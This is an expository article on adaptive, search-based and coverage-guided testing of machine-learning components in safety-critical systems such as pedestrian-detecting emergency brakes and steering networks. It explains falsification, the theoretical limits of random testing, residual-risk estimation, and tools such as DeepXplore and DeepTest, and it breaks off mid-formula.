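# Adaptive Testing for Failures in Machine-Learning Components of Safety-Critical Systems

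## What adaptive testing is and what it is asked to find

Adaptive testing is a way of looking for failures in a system by using the results of earlier tests to choose each new one. Engineers use it when failures are rare and every test takes time or costs money. Many of the systems tested this way contain a component trained on data, such as the detector that recognises pedestrians for a car's emergency brakes. The *system under test* may be that component or the whole vehicle. The *test budget* is the number of tests or hours of computing available to the engineers, and adaptive testing is worthwhile only if it finds more failures within that budget than random testing would.

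### Why a learned component resists ordinary testing

A tester of ordinary software compares what a program does with a written specification of what it should do, but nobody has a complete specification for recognising a pedestrian. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, found that the functional-safety standard for road vehicles assumes every component is fully specified. Developers can write down parts of the definition, such as that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, and use them to filter out some false detections. The rest of the definition exists only as examples in a training set, which is necessarily incomplete.

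Developers can instead set a maximum error rate. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents an open-source emergency-braking system that runs in a simulator, and requires its detector to miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 m. Engineers can check this rate on labelled images, but a single missed pedestrian doesn't violate the requirement. The detector could also meet it while posing a serious danger, for example if all the pedestrians it missed were children running out from behind parked cars.

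The number of possible inputs is a further obstacle. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, point out that a colour camera with 1000 × 600 pixels can produce 256 to the power of 1,800,000 different images, a number with more than four million digits. Describing scenes rather than pixels leaves fewer possibilities, but still too many to test them all. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, described road scenes by 32 attributes, such as weather, road type and vehicle speed, which still left more than 2³² combinations. Simulating one combination took up to 20 or 30 minutes.

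Failures in a trained network are hard to trace to their cause. A *failure* is an observed violation of a requirement, and a *defect* is whatever in the system causes it. In conventional code the defect is often a line that someone can find and correct, but a trained network's output depends on many weights at once, and no single line of code is wrong. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, trace low accuracy to a mixture of training data, learning program and software library, whose errors can amplify or mask one another. Some established checks also don't apply to networks. For example, the road-vehicle standard recommends against using one variable name for several purposes, but Salay and colleagues observe that a network has nothing that corresponds to this.

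Mathematical proof would remove the need for sampling. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) found that the proof methods of that time either handled only small networks or gave approximate answers. Testing can handle large networks because it only has to show that a failure exists, and it cannot prove that there are none.

### The loop, and an example

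Consider a car travelling at a steady 15 m/s (54 km/h) with a forward camera, a learned detector, and a controller that brakes when the detector reports a pedestrian on a collision course. A pedestrian waits out of sight beside the road and starts to cross when the car comes within a certain distance. Two numbers define a *scenario*: the pedestrian's speed, between 0.5 and 3 m/s, and this trigger distance, between 0 and 60 m. Sorokin, Munaro and Safin (2023), in *OpenSBT*, used the same ranges to test an emergency-braking system in simulation, but also varied the car's speed.

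Suppose that the system fails on 0.1% of this space. The figure is an assumption for the sake of arithmetic, not a measurement. The scenarios on which the system fails form the *failure region*; as a single rectangle it would measure 0.1 m/s by 1.5 m, inside a space of 2.5 m/s by 60 m. Random tests that spread evenly over the space need a thousand attempts on average to hit it once, and about 3,000 for a 95% chance of hitting it at all. At 20 minutes each, 3,000 simulations take 1,000 hours. A regular grid with cells the size of the rectangle needs 25 × 40 = 1,000 tests, which sounds tolerable until the car's speed joins as a third variable with 30 steps and the count becomes 30,000. (Borg and colleagues did use grids for their braking system. They considered them a necessary start for a safety argument, with adaptive search as a possible complement.)

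An adaptive method replaces the fixed plan with a loop:

1. Propose one or more scenarios. The first batch is usually random.
2. Run them in the simulator and record the positions and speeds of car and pedestrian at each moment.
3. Score each run.
4. Update the rule that proposes scenarios, so that it favours the neighbourhood of promising runs while still trying other places.
5. Return to the first step, until the budget runs out.

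Methods differ mostly in the update step. An evolutionary algorithm keeps the best scenarios, mixes their values and changes some at random. Other methods fit a statistical model to the results so far, or train a second learning system to make the system under test fail. A random baseline has no update step, so it is the natural comparison.

The *oracle* determines whether a run passed or failed, while the *fitness function* measures how close the run came to failing. Sorokin and colleagues used two fitness functions, the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian during the run and the car's speed at that moment. Their oracle declared a failure only when the distance was zero and the speed was above zero, so a pedestrian walking into a car that had already stopped did not count.

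The graded score gives the search a direction. Suppose four tests end with minimum distances of 11, 8, 3 and 6 m. All four pass, so an algorithm that receives only the verdicts has no basis for favouring one part of the space over another. With the distances, it can propose new scenarios close to the one that ended at 3 m. If a slightly faster pedestrian reduces the distance to 2.1 m and a slightly slower one increases it to 3.8 m, the algorithm next tries faster pedestrians. A few dozen runs may then reach a region that random testing would take a thousand runs to hit.

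That depends on the distance shrinking as scenarios approach the failure region, which may not happen with a learned detector. The detector could work well up to some pedestrian speed and miss the pedestrian entirely above it. The car would then stop with the same 3 m to spare everywhere around the region, so the minimum distance would guide the search no better than a pass-or-fail result. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, warn more generally that such scores can change abruptly and have many local minima, where a search gets stuck.

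The choice of score also determines which failures a search favours. *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (2023) describes a replication of an earlier emergency-braking study. In the replication, researchers measured distance from the front of the car, so frontal collisions scored as more serious. The original study also scored the detector's certainty that it had found a pedestrian, and favoured high certainty because its designers wanted failures of the braking function, not of the object detector. A search for detector failures would favour low certainty instead.

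### Testing the component or the whole system

*Offline testing* gives a model separate inputs, such as labelled images, and compares its outputs with the right answers. *Online testing* puts the model in a loop with a vehicle and its surroundings, usually simulated, where each output changes the images that come next. (These are Ul Haq and colleagues' definitions; Zhang and colleagues use "online" for tests after deployment.)

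Offline and online testing need different oracles. Offline, someone has to know the correct answer for every image, including images that the testing method has just generated. Where no label exists, the tester can use a *pseudo-oracle*, which *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) describes as running several systems built for the same task and treating disagreement as a sign of error. Online, the problem largely disappears because the simulator holds the position of each body, so a collision is easy to recognise even though nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels.

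Whether a network is tested offline or online also affects the result. Ul Haq and colleagues tested three steering networks both ways on the same 90 simulated scenarios. A network passed offline if its average steering error stayed below 2.5°, and online if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre. The two results differed on 45.5%, 63.3% and 60.0% of the scenarios, depending on the network. In all but two of these cases, the network passed offline but the simulated car strayed too far. In one run the error never reached 1° on any image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 m from the centre because small errors added up. The researchers set the thresholds by judgement, and the percentages depend on that choice, but they report that a stricter offline limit did not change the conclusion.

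Steering may be an extreme case, since every small error moves the car. For braking, offline testing can instead overstate the danger. If a detector misses a pedestrian in one frame and finds her a tenth of a second later, the miss counts as an error offline but may do no harm. Dreossi and colleagues designed their method to account for this. It looks for misclassifications and then checks in the full simulation which of them violate the safety requirement.

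Methods also differ in how much access they need to the system's internals. *White-box* methods use the internals, such as the activity of a network's neurons. *Black-box* methods use only inputs and outputs, so they apply to almost any system, including products whose makers will not disclose the design. Corso and colleagues place *grey-box* methods, which use partial knowledge of the internals, in between.

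### Four goals

Corso and colleagues define three tasks that "finding failures" can refer to. Here, $x$ is a scenario or a sequence of disturbances, such as sensor noise and the movements of other road users. The outcome of $x$ is $f(x)$, the set of outcomes that satisfy the requirement is $\psi$, and $p(x)$ is how likely $x$ is in real operation.

- *Any failure*: find some $x$ with $f(x) \notin \psi$. The literature calls this falsification.
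- *The most likely failure*: among all $x$ with $f(x) \notin \psi$, find the one with the largest $p(x)$.
- *The failure probability*: compute $P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}[\mathbb{1}\{f(x) \notin \psi\}]$, the chance that the system fails when scenarios occur as often as $p$ prescribes.

A fourth goal is to find a varied set of failures. This is often the most useful goal for the engineers who must repair the system, because they learn little more from five hundred collisions with the same cause than from one.

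The braking example shows how far these goals can diverge. Suppose the failure region has two patches. One covers 0.08% of the space and involves people running at nearly 3 m/s. The other covers 0.02% and involves people walking at about 1.4 m/s. Walkers are far more common than runners on real roads, so suppose also that scenarios in the walkers' patch occur ten times as often as under even sampling, and those in the runners' patch a tenth as often. The failure probability is then 10 × 0.02% + 0.1 × 0.08% = 0.208%, about twice the 0.1% of the space that fails.

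Suppose a search follows the minimum distance into the runners' patch, stays there, and returns 500 collisions from 800 tests. It succeeds as a search for any failure, but it finds only one of the two kinds of failure and misses the most likely failure, which lies among the walkers. Its 62.5% failure rate is unrelated to the 0.208% rate on the road, and the runners' patch accounts for only about 4% of that risk.

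Sampling scenarios at their real frequencies gives an unbiased estimate of the failure probability, given enough tests, but it takes about 480 tests on average to find each failure and 12,500 to find each one that involves a runner. *Importance sampling* needs fewer tests. It draws more of them from scenarios where failures are common, then weights each result to correct for the oversampling.

*Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) observes that falsification methods tend to converge on a single kind of failure, and that the cross-entropy method, a common form of importance sampling, may break down when failures fall into several separate groups. Measures of success also depend on the goal of testing. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) measures falsification by the share of tests that fail, and the search for the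 most likely failure by the likelihood of the best one found. A method can outperform another on one measure and do worse on the other, so a claim that it is "more efficient" means little without a stated goal.

A search that finds no failures is even harder to interpret. In a post on the survey's subject, the Stanford AI Lab lists as an open problem how confident one can be in a system's safety after such a search.

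### Origins

Most of the methods come from older lines of work. *Search-based software testing* treats the choice of test inputs as an optimisation problem and uses general-purpose search methods, such as evolutionary algorithms, to solve it. *Fuzzing* feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs and watches for crashes. Coverage-guided fuzzing keeps an input for further alteration if it reaches code that no earlier input reached. Researchers later adapted this idea to neural networks by tracking which neurons an input activates instead of which code it reaches.

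*Falsification* comes from control engineering. The requirement is written as a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about signals over time, and tools such as Breach and S-TaLiRo search for an input that violates it. The formula also supplies the fitness function, called *robustness*, which is positive when the requirement holds and negative when the system violates it. Dreossi and colleagues give the example of a car that must always stay more than 5 m from an obstacle. For this requirement, the robustness of a run is the minimum distance to the obstacle, which software testers use as their score, minus 5 m.

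### Kinds of evidence

Claims about these methods rest on different kinds of evidence. Mathematical analysis can establish how much any method could gain over random tests, under stated assumptions. An experiment by a method's inventors shows that it can work on the systems and simulator they chose, compared with the random baseline they chose. A replication or an open competition shows whether the advantage remains when other people make those choices. Human judges need to decide whether a generated image still shows a recognisable pedestrian, because a count of failing tests cannot settle that question. Repeating a failing scenario in a second simulator or on a test track helps separate faults of the system from quirks of the first simulator. Industry reports and surveys of practitioners show whether engineers use the methods on real products and what stops them, while safety standards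 set out what an assessor will expect a manufacturer to demonstrate.

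## What theory says about the gain over random testing

### How long random testing takes

Let $p$ be the probability that a random test fails. The first failure comes at test $n$ when the first $n-1$ tests pass and the next one fails, which has probability $(1-p)^{n-1}p$. Chen, Kuo and Merkel (2004), in *On the statistical properties of the F-measure*, identify this as a geometric distribution. The mean number of tests to the first failure, $E$, satisfies $E = 1 + (1-p)E$, because the tester always runs one test and, if it passes, needs another $E$ tests on average. This gives $E = 1/p$. In the braking example, $p$ is 0.001, so the mean is 1,000 tests.

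Campaigns vary widely around that mean. Half find a failure within 693 tests and one in twenty within about 51, while another one in twenty still have not found one after 3,000. If a researcher runs random testing and an adaptive method only once each, the worse method can therefore easily find a failure in fewer tests.

### Spreading the tests apart

*Adaptive random testing* uses the positions of earlier tests but no score. Before each test, it generates a handful of random candidates, measures each one's distance from the nearest earlier test, and runs the candidate with the largest distance. Suppose earlier braking tests used trigger distances of 10 and 40 m, and the new candidates are 12, 27 and 45 m, all at the same pedestrian speed. The candidates' nearest neighbours are 2, 13 and 5 m away, so the method runs the test at 27 m.

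Spreading tests apart helps if failures lie close together, because then a scenario next to one that passed will probably pass too. *Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2009) cites several studies that found such clusters, including one of nuclear-reactor control functions in which virtually every fault produced one connected failure region. In an experiment on 12 numerical programs with deliberately inserted errors, adaptive random testing mostly needed 30–50% fewer tests than random testing to reach the first failure. This evidence comes from conventional software, and failures of a learned detector may not cluster in the same way.

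The method also needs a sensible measure of distance. Chen and colleagues say it should reflect how likely two inputs are to fail together, and note that with a meaningless measure the method is just random testing with more computation. In the braking example, a difference of 1 m/s covers 40% of the range of pedestrian speeds, but 1 m covers less than 2% of the range of trigger distances, so the tester has to rescale the two variables before combining them. Distance between images is harder to define, since two pictures of the same pedestrian can differ in almost every pixel.

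A saving of about half is also the most that any method of this kind can achieve on average. Chen and Merkel proved this in *An upper bound on software testing effectiveness* (2008). They imagine a tester who knows the size, shape and orientation of the failure region but has no idea where it lies, so that every location is equally likely. The region covers a share $p$ of the space. A test that passes rules out only those locations where the region would have covered that point, which are a share $p$ of all locations (ignoring the edges of the space). After $n$ tests the tester has ruled out at most $np$ of them, so the chance of having found nothing is at least $1-np$. Adding up these chances gives a lower limit on the mean number of tests:

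$$\sum_{n=0}^{1/p-1}(1-np) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{p}+1\right)$$

For $p = 0.001$ the limit is 500.5 tests. A regular grid with cells the size of the failure region reaches this limit in any test order, so under these assumptions no plan can do better than the 25 × 40 grid in the braking example. At 20 minutes per simulation, the grid saves about 167 of the 333 hours that random testing would take, entirely because no two tests cover the same area.

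Chen and Merkel's limit applies only to finding the first failure. Once a tester has found one, nearby inputs are likely to fail too, so a method that searches close to it can collect hundreds of failing tests with little effort. An adaptive method can therefore produce fifty times as many failing tests as random testing without contradicting the limit.

### The cost of choosing each test

Running fewer tests does not always take less time. Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive random testing*, ran nearly ten trillion tests on 3,727 programs with artificial errors and concluded that the time spent computing distances probably makes adaptive random testing impractical in most situations. Biagiola, Feldt and Tonella (2025), in *Adaptive Random Testing with Qgrams*, give figures for one program, which classifies triangles and failed on about 15 inputs in a million. Random testing exposed the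 error in 10.3 milliseconds on average, while adaptive random testing took 47.7 minutes and did not use significantly fewer tests.

In *Testing insights* (2011), the software developer Bertrand Meyer wrote that he would disbelieve any conclusion about testing that rests on artificial errors until he saw evidence to the contrary. His objection applies equally to the 12 programs that supplied the early evidence for the method.

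For simulated driving, the time spent computing distances hardly matters. Suppose the method does halve the number of tests, from $1/p$ to $1/(2p)$, and compares ten candidates each time with every earlier test. It saves time only if running a test takes more than about $10/(4p)$ times as long as computing a distance. This threshold is about 165,000 for the triangle program, which Arcuri and Briand thought very unlikely to be met in practice, and 2,500 for the braking example. If computing a distance takes a microsecond, a 20-minute simulation takes 1.2 billion times as long, and computing all the distances for the braking example would take little more than a second.

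Biagiola and colleagues reduced the overhead for fast programs too. Their method keeps a running count of the short character sequences in earlier inputs and compares each candidate with that count instead of with every earlier input. The ratio needed to save time then falls to ten. In simulations with rare artificial errors, the method needed roughly a tenth as many tests as random testing. This is consistent with Chen and Merkel's limit of a factor of two because that limit is an average over all possible locations of the failures, and a particular error may lie among the inputs that a method tends to select.

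Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, made a more general argument about testing time. They divide the space of tests into parts in which either every test fails or every test passes. An ideal systematic method tests every part exactly once, and each of its tests takes $c$ times as long as a random one. Random testing wastes some tests on parts it has already tested, and does so more often as the campaign goes on.

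Böhme and Paul, in *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing*, an earlier version of the analysis, work through a case with 100 equal parts and $c = 2$. In the time that 80 random tests take, random testing visits 55% of the space on average and the systematic method 40%. They draw level at 80% of the space, after the time of 160 random tests, and from then on the systematic method leads. For a tester who wants to visit a share $x$ of the space, random testing is faster on average whenever

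$$c > \frac{1}{e\,x(1-x)}$$

where $e$ is about 2.718 and $x$ is at least 63%. At 90% the threshold is about 4.1, so if a random test takes 20 minutes, the systematic method loses once it needs more than 82 minutes per test. At 99% the threshold is nearly 40. These figures are ceilings that hold for any division of the space, and random testing often wins at lower costs. With equal parts the methods break even at about 2.6 when $x$ is 90%.

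The threshold also depends on how much time is available for testing. Suppose the braking scenarios fall into 1,000 equal cells, only one of which fails. With enough time for 300 random tests, Böhme and Paul's formula puts the threshold at 1.16 times the length of a random test, or 23 minutes per systematic test. Random testing rarely lands in the same cell twice in so short a campaign, so avoiding repeats gains little. With time for 3,000 random tests, the threshold rises to 3.16 times, or 63 minutes. Böhme and Paul also propose starting with random tests and switching to the systematic method once that method is likely to discover more per hour. In 24,000 simulated campaigns, this hybrid did about as well as the better of the two methods or beat it.

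Their systematic method does not use its results to choose later tests, and they exclude searches that aim for a single failure. If an adaptive search of that kind needs 50 tests where random testing needs 1,000, it saves computing time as long as each of its tests takes less than 20 times as long. Fitting a statistical model for one minute between 20-minute simulations adds only 5% to the time per test.

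An adaptive search can take longer than random testing even when it needs fewer simulations, because random tests can run in parallel. If each simulation takes 20 minutes, 100 machines can run 1,000 random simulations in a little over three hours. A search that runs 50 simulations one after another takes almost 17 hours, though it uses a twentieth of the computing. Methods that propose tests in batches reduce this delay by running each batch in parallel.

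### Why a graded score can do better

David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 "no free lunch" theorems for optimisation show that all search methods, including random testing, perform equally well on average under certain conditions. The space of tests must be finite, every possible assignment of scores to tests must be equally likely, and no method may repeat a test.

A small case shows why. Three scenarios A, B and C lie in a row, and each either passes or fails, so there are eight possible systems. If a tester finds that A fails, four systems remain. B fails in two of them and C also fails in two, so it makes no difference that B is next to A.

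The theorem implies that no search method is best for every conceivable system, so any claim that one method is better rests on an assumption about the system under test. Methods can still differ on real systems. In most of the score assignments that the theorem averages over, neighbouring tests have unrelated scores. The distance between a car and a pedestrian, however, usually changes gradually as the pedestrian's speed changes, and adaptive search exploits that regularity.

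Adaptive testing can also gain far more than a factor of two over random testing, because Chen and Merkel's limit assumes that a passing test rules out only the locations where the failure region would have covered that point. With a graded score, the tester can also learn in which direction the failures lie. If only one of 1,000 ordered trigger distances fails, a tester who sees only pass or fail needs about 500 runs on average to find it. But if the minimum distance to the pedestrian shrinks steadily as the trigger distance approaches the failing value from either side, the tester can run two scenarios, one third and two thirds of the way along the remaining range, and discard the outer third next to the one with the larger minimum distance. Each pair leaves two thirds of the candidates, so 17 pairs, or 34 runs, reduce 1,000 candidates to about one.

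The gain grows when a failure requires several conditions at once. Böhme (2023), in a talk on fuzzing, describes a program that crashes only if its four input characters are exactly "bad!". Each character has 256 possible values, so random testing takes about four billion attempts. In this program, each correct character causes new code to run, so a coverage-guided fuzzer that changes one character at a time can store partly correct inputs and build on them. Finding the first correct character takes about 1,000 attempts. The second takes about 2,000, because the fuzzer now divides its attempts between two stored inputs. Finding all four takes about 10,000 attempts in total.

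This advantage disappears when the score is flat, as it is for the detector that misses every pedestrian above a certain speed. The tester then has only verdicts to work with, and Chen and Merkel's limit applies again.

A deceptive score is worse, because it leads the search away from the failures. Suppose that the car brakes late for runners but always stops half a metre short, while the detector misses a few slow walkers completely. The minimum distance shrinks as the pedestrian's speed increases, so the search moves towards the runners, where it will never find a collision. If it runs 95% of its tests there and chooses the other 5% at random, it needs about 20,000 tests on average to find the failure that random testing finds in 1,000. Without any random tests, the search may never find the failure.

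Engineers can limit this loss by choosing some of the tests at random. If every second test is random, the first failure takes at most about 2,000 tests on average, however poorly the score guides the search. When the score is good, the random tests roughly double the total, so a search that would have needed 50 tests needs about 100.

### What a campaign without failures shows

If $n$ independent random tests all pass, the failure probability is probably small. A system with failure probability $p$ passes all $n$ tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives a 95% upper confidence bound of approximately $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 passes and no failures, the bound is 0.1%.

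The result holds only for the distribution that supplied the tests. If the tester spread them evenly over the space, $3/n$ bounds the share of the space that fails, not the risk on the road. In the earlier example with walkers and runners, 0.1% of the space failed, but the failure probability in traffic was 0.208%. Showing that a risk is low also takes a very large sample. To show that fewer than one scenario in a million fails, a tester needs three million passes, which take a million hours at 20 minutes each. Testers use importance sampling partly to reduce the number of tests they need.

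The 3/n rule does not apply to an adaptive search as a whole, because the search does not draw its tests independently from operating conditions. Suppose a search runs 100 random scenarios from real traffic, then 2,900 more around the closest near miss, and all of them pass. The rule can use only the first 100, so the upper limit on the chance of failure is 3%, not 0.1%. The other 2,900 are good evidence about scenarios close to the near miss, but they don't limit the chance of failure anywhere else.

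Researchers on fuzzing have tried to estimate the *residual risk* after such a campaign, which is the probability that the next test reveals a new error. *STADS* (2018), a statistical framework by Böhme, borrows its methods from ecology, where biologists estimate how many species they have yet to see. In software, the "species" are pieces of code that a test can reach. The standard Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next test reaches a new species is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of tests. If 10,000 inputs have reached 20 branches of the code only once each, the estimate is 0.2%. In Böhme's framework, the chance of reaching a new species is an upper limit on the residual risk.

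This estimate assumes that future inputs will resemble past ones, which is untrue of an adaptive fuzzer. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call the resulting estimation error *adaptive bias*, which arises because the chance of finding a particular bug increases as the campaign goes on. In the four-character program, for example, about one random input in four billion causes a crash, but once the fuzzer has stored an input that starts with "bad", about one new attempt in 4,000 does. The paper found that estimators designed for non-adaptive fuzzing substantially understate the risk of an adaptive campaign, so an engineer who relies on them may stop a campaign that needs to run orders of magnitude longer. It proposes two new classes of estimator to correct for the bias.

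Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, found an error in the opposite direction. One input can reach a thousand new pieces of code at once, and the Good–Turing estimate counts each piece separately. In their example, 100 runs leave 1,021 pieces of code that were each reached by only one run, so the estimate is 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Their estimator instead counts the runs that reached at least one such piece. Three runs did, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, its median error was a fifth of the Good–Turing estimate's. They also report smaller errors in experiments with adaptive fuzzing, but their mathematical analysis doesn't cover that case because it assumes that the distribution of inputs stays fixed.

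Applying any of these estimators to a learned detector requires a further assumption. A neural network typically runs the same code on every image, so testers would have to count something else, such as combinations of weather, road type and pedestrian speed. The estimate would be an upper bound on the residual risk only if every new failure came with a combination that no earlier test had covered.

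## Coverage-guided testing of image models: the inventors' experiments

### From lines of code to neurons

Testers of ordinary software measure *code coverage*, for example the share of a program's statements that at least one test has run. Tests can't reveal an error in a statement they never run, so low coverage points to a gap in the tests. Some standards set a minimum; *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) cites a standard for space software that requires 100% statement coverage at two levels of criticality.

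Code coverage is of little use for a neural network. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, measured it on 15 networks, and ten randomly chosen inputs ran all of the code in every one. They proposed *neuron coverage* instead. A neuron is a unit that combines numbers from the previous layer of the network and outputs one number, and it counts as active when that number exceeds a threshold $t$. For a set of neurons $N$ and a set of test inputs $T$,

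$$\text{NCov}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \text{out}(n,x) > t \text{ for at least one } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

where $\text{out}(n,x)$ is the output of neuron $n$ on input $x$. (The formula printed in the paper has "for all $x$", but the text and the experiments use "at least one".)

Consider an invented pedestrian detector with four neurons and a threshold of 0.5. It reports a pedestrian when the outputs of neurons 1 and 2 add up to more than 1.2. A tester runs three images in order:

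| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Result | Coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: pedestrian in daylight | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | found | 50% |
| B: the same pedestrian at dusk | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 | found | 75% |
| C: the same pedestrian, half hidden by a car | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.30 | missed | 75% |

Image B raises coverage because it activates neuron 3, but the detector handles it correctly. Image C activates only neurons that A already activated, yet their outputs add up to 1.15 and the detector misses the pedestrian. A coverage-guided search would keep B and make more images from it. If the search happened to try C, it would record a failure but would not explore the images around C.

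The result also depends on the threshold. At 0.75, only neuron 1 is active and the three images cover 25% of the neurons. The same effect appears in real networks. Pei and colleagues tested three networks on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. With a threshold of 0.75, the 10,000 test images covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in the three networks. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) describes neuron coverage with a threshold of zero and cites an experiment in which 25 randomly chosen MNIST images covered nearly 100%.

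A model can also make many errors on tests that cover all of its neurons. Pei and colleagues' 10,000 test files for three detectors of malicious PDF documents covered 100% of the neurons, but the detectors still misclassified between 3.5% and 3.9% of the files. Once coverage reaches 100%, it can no longer guide a search towards the remaining errors.

The argument for the measure is that neurons tend to respond to different features, so an inactive neuron suggests that a learned rule has not been tested. Pei and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one neuron for noses and another for the colour red, and that mistakes a clown's red nose for part of a car. The example also shows that coverage can be complete without any test combining the two features, because one photograph of an ordinary face and another of a red car are enough to activate both neurons.

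### Several models as each other's oracle

Pei and colleagues' tool DeepXplore uses a pseudo-oracle. It treats disagreement between several models as a sign of error, so nobody has to label the images it generates. Software testers call this *differential testing*.

The tool starts from a seed image $x$ that all the models assign to the same class $c$. It picks one model, $j$, and tries to change that model's answer while the others keep theirs. It does this by maximising

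$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] - \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] + \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

where $F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that model $k$ gives to class $c$, and $f_n(x)$ is the output of a neuron that no test has activated so far. The weight $\lambda_1$ sets how strongly the search lowers model $j$'s confidence, and $\lambda_2$ sets the importance of coverage.

Suppose that three models each give a probability of 0.90 to the digit 7, with $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 0$. The objective is 0.90 + 0.90 − 0.90 = 0.90. If a darker image lowers the probabilities to 0.88 and 0.85 for the first two models and 0.40 for the third, the objective rises to 1.33, so the search continues to darken the image. The full procedure is:

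1. Take a seed image on which all models agree, and choose model $j$ at random.
2. Choose a neuron that is still inactive, and compute the gradient of the objective with respect to the pixels. The gradient gives the direction of change that raises the objective fastest.
3. Adjust the gradient so that it makes only permitted changes, and move the image one step along it.
4. If model $j$ now disagrees with the others, save the image, update the record of active neurons and go to the next seed. Otherwise return to step 2.
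5. Stop when coverage reaches a chosen target.

The permitted changes to images imitate conditions at a camera. The tool can brighten or darken every pixel by the same amount, cover one rectangle as if something blocked the lens, or add several tiny black rectangles to imitate dirt. For PDF files and Android apps, it changes only certain features, such as adding entries to an app's list of permissions.

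Pei and colleagues tested three networks on each of five datasets: MNIST, the ImageNet collection of photographs, road images from a driving competition, PDF files and Android apps. With 2,000 seeds per network, the tool found between 789 and 2,000 inputs on which the networks disagreed, and between 1,720 and 1,930 for the steering networks. Finding each input took about a second on average on a laptop. In one case, a network steered left on a road image and right, towards the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy. Pei and colleagues describe this as a crash, but they tested the network offline, without a real or simulated car.

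These results show that small changes in lighting can make image models disagree, and that gradients find such changes quickly. It is less clear whether neuron coverage contributed. Pei and colleagues' images covered 34.4% more neurons on average than the same number of randomly selected test images. However, they did not compare the number of failures they found with the number that random brightness changes would have found.

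Pei and colleagues ran the search on MNIST with and without the coverage term. In three trials, coverage guidance reduced the number of disagreements from 871 to 776, from 789 to 680 and from 734 to 658. Neuron coverage rose by just over one percentage point each time. They argue that the loss is worthwhile because the images became 7% to 30% more diverse. But they measured diversity as the total difference in pixel values between a generated image and its seed, and this experiment permitted only lighting changes. The increase may therefore mean only that the search brightened or darkened the images more, not that it found more kinds of failure.

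Differential testing misses any error that all the models make. Pei and colleagues consider such shared errors unlikely because most networks are built and trained independently. But their three steering networks had similar designs and learned from the same driving images, so a situation missing from those images could mislead all three. The method also has trouble finding disagreements between very similar models. When the training sets of two networks differed by one image out of 60,000, the tool found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. With 10,000 differing images, it needed 257 steps on average. This makes the method less suitable for comparing successive versions of one detector.

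### Weather and camera changes for steering models

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, removed the need for several models. Their oracle is a *metamorphic relation*, a rule about how the output should change when the input changes in a known way. If an engineer adds fog to a road image, for example, the correct steering angle stays nearly the same. The relation needs some tolerance, because a car can follow a road safely at slightly different angles:

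$$(\hat\theta_i - \theta_{t,i})^2 \le \lambda\, \text{MSE}_{\text{orig}}$$

Here $\hat\theta_i$ is the human driver's angle for original image $i$, $\theta_{t,i}$ is the network's angle for the changed image, and $\text{MSE}_{\text{orig}}$ is the network's mean squared error on the original images. A change that violates this inequality counts as a failure. The seed images still need labels, but each generated image uses its seed's label.

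The tool applies nine changes: brightness, contrast, blur, rain, fog, shifting, scaling, shearing and rotation. Its guided search applies two changes to an image and keeps the result if it activates a new neuron. It then tries to change that image further, starting with the kinds of change that have already raised coverage.

Tian and colleagues tested three networks from the driving competition and reported 6,339 failures with $\lambda = 5$. Fog accounted for 4,448 of them, rain for 741, single simple changes for 330, and the coverage-guided search for 820, only about 13% of the total. One network, Rambo, accounted for 4,112 of the fog failures.

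The choice of $\lambda$ largely determines these totals. Rambo's mean squared error was 0.05 on a scale where 1 stands for 25°, so $\lambda = 5$ allows an error of 12.5°. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 reduces the fog failures from 9,018 to 2,801 and the simple-change failures from 23,391 to 3. For the simple changes, Tian and colleagues had already excluded settings that raised the average error too much, because a large rotation can alter the correct steering angle. They themselves also inspected the reported failures and judged 130, or 2%, to be false alarms. Independent judges would be a stronger check on whether the generated images are valid.

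The guided search reached high coverage with few images. On one network, 100 original images covered 46% of the neurons, 7,000 images with one change each covered 75%, and 254 images from the guided search covered 88%. But the guided images combined several changes, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of guidance from that of combining changes.

The same difficulty affects the failure count. The guided search produced 1,339 images across the three networks, and if all 820 failures came from these images, 61% of the images caused failures. That rate is high, but images that have gone through several changes are more distorted. Tian and colleagues did not run an unguided search that combined as many changes and count its failures. They did show that the generated images were useful for training. When they retrained one network with fog and rain images, its mean squared error on other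 foggy images fell from 0.18 to 0.10.

### Finer measures of activation

DeepGauge replaces the single threshold with the range of outputs that each neuron produced on the training data. *K-multisection neuron coverage* divides this range into $k$ equal sections and measures the share that the tests have reached. If $S_i^n$ is section $i$ of neuron $n$, then

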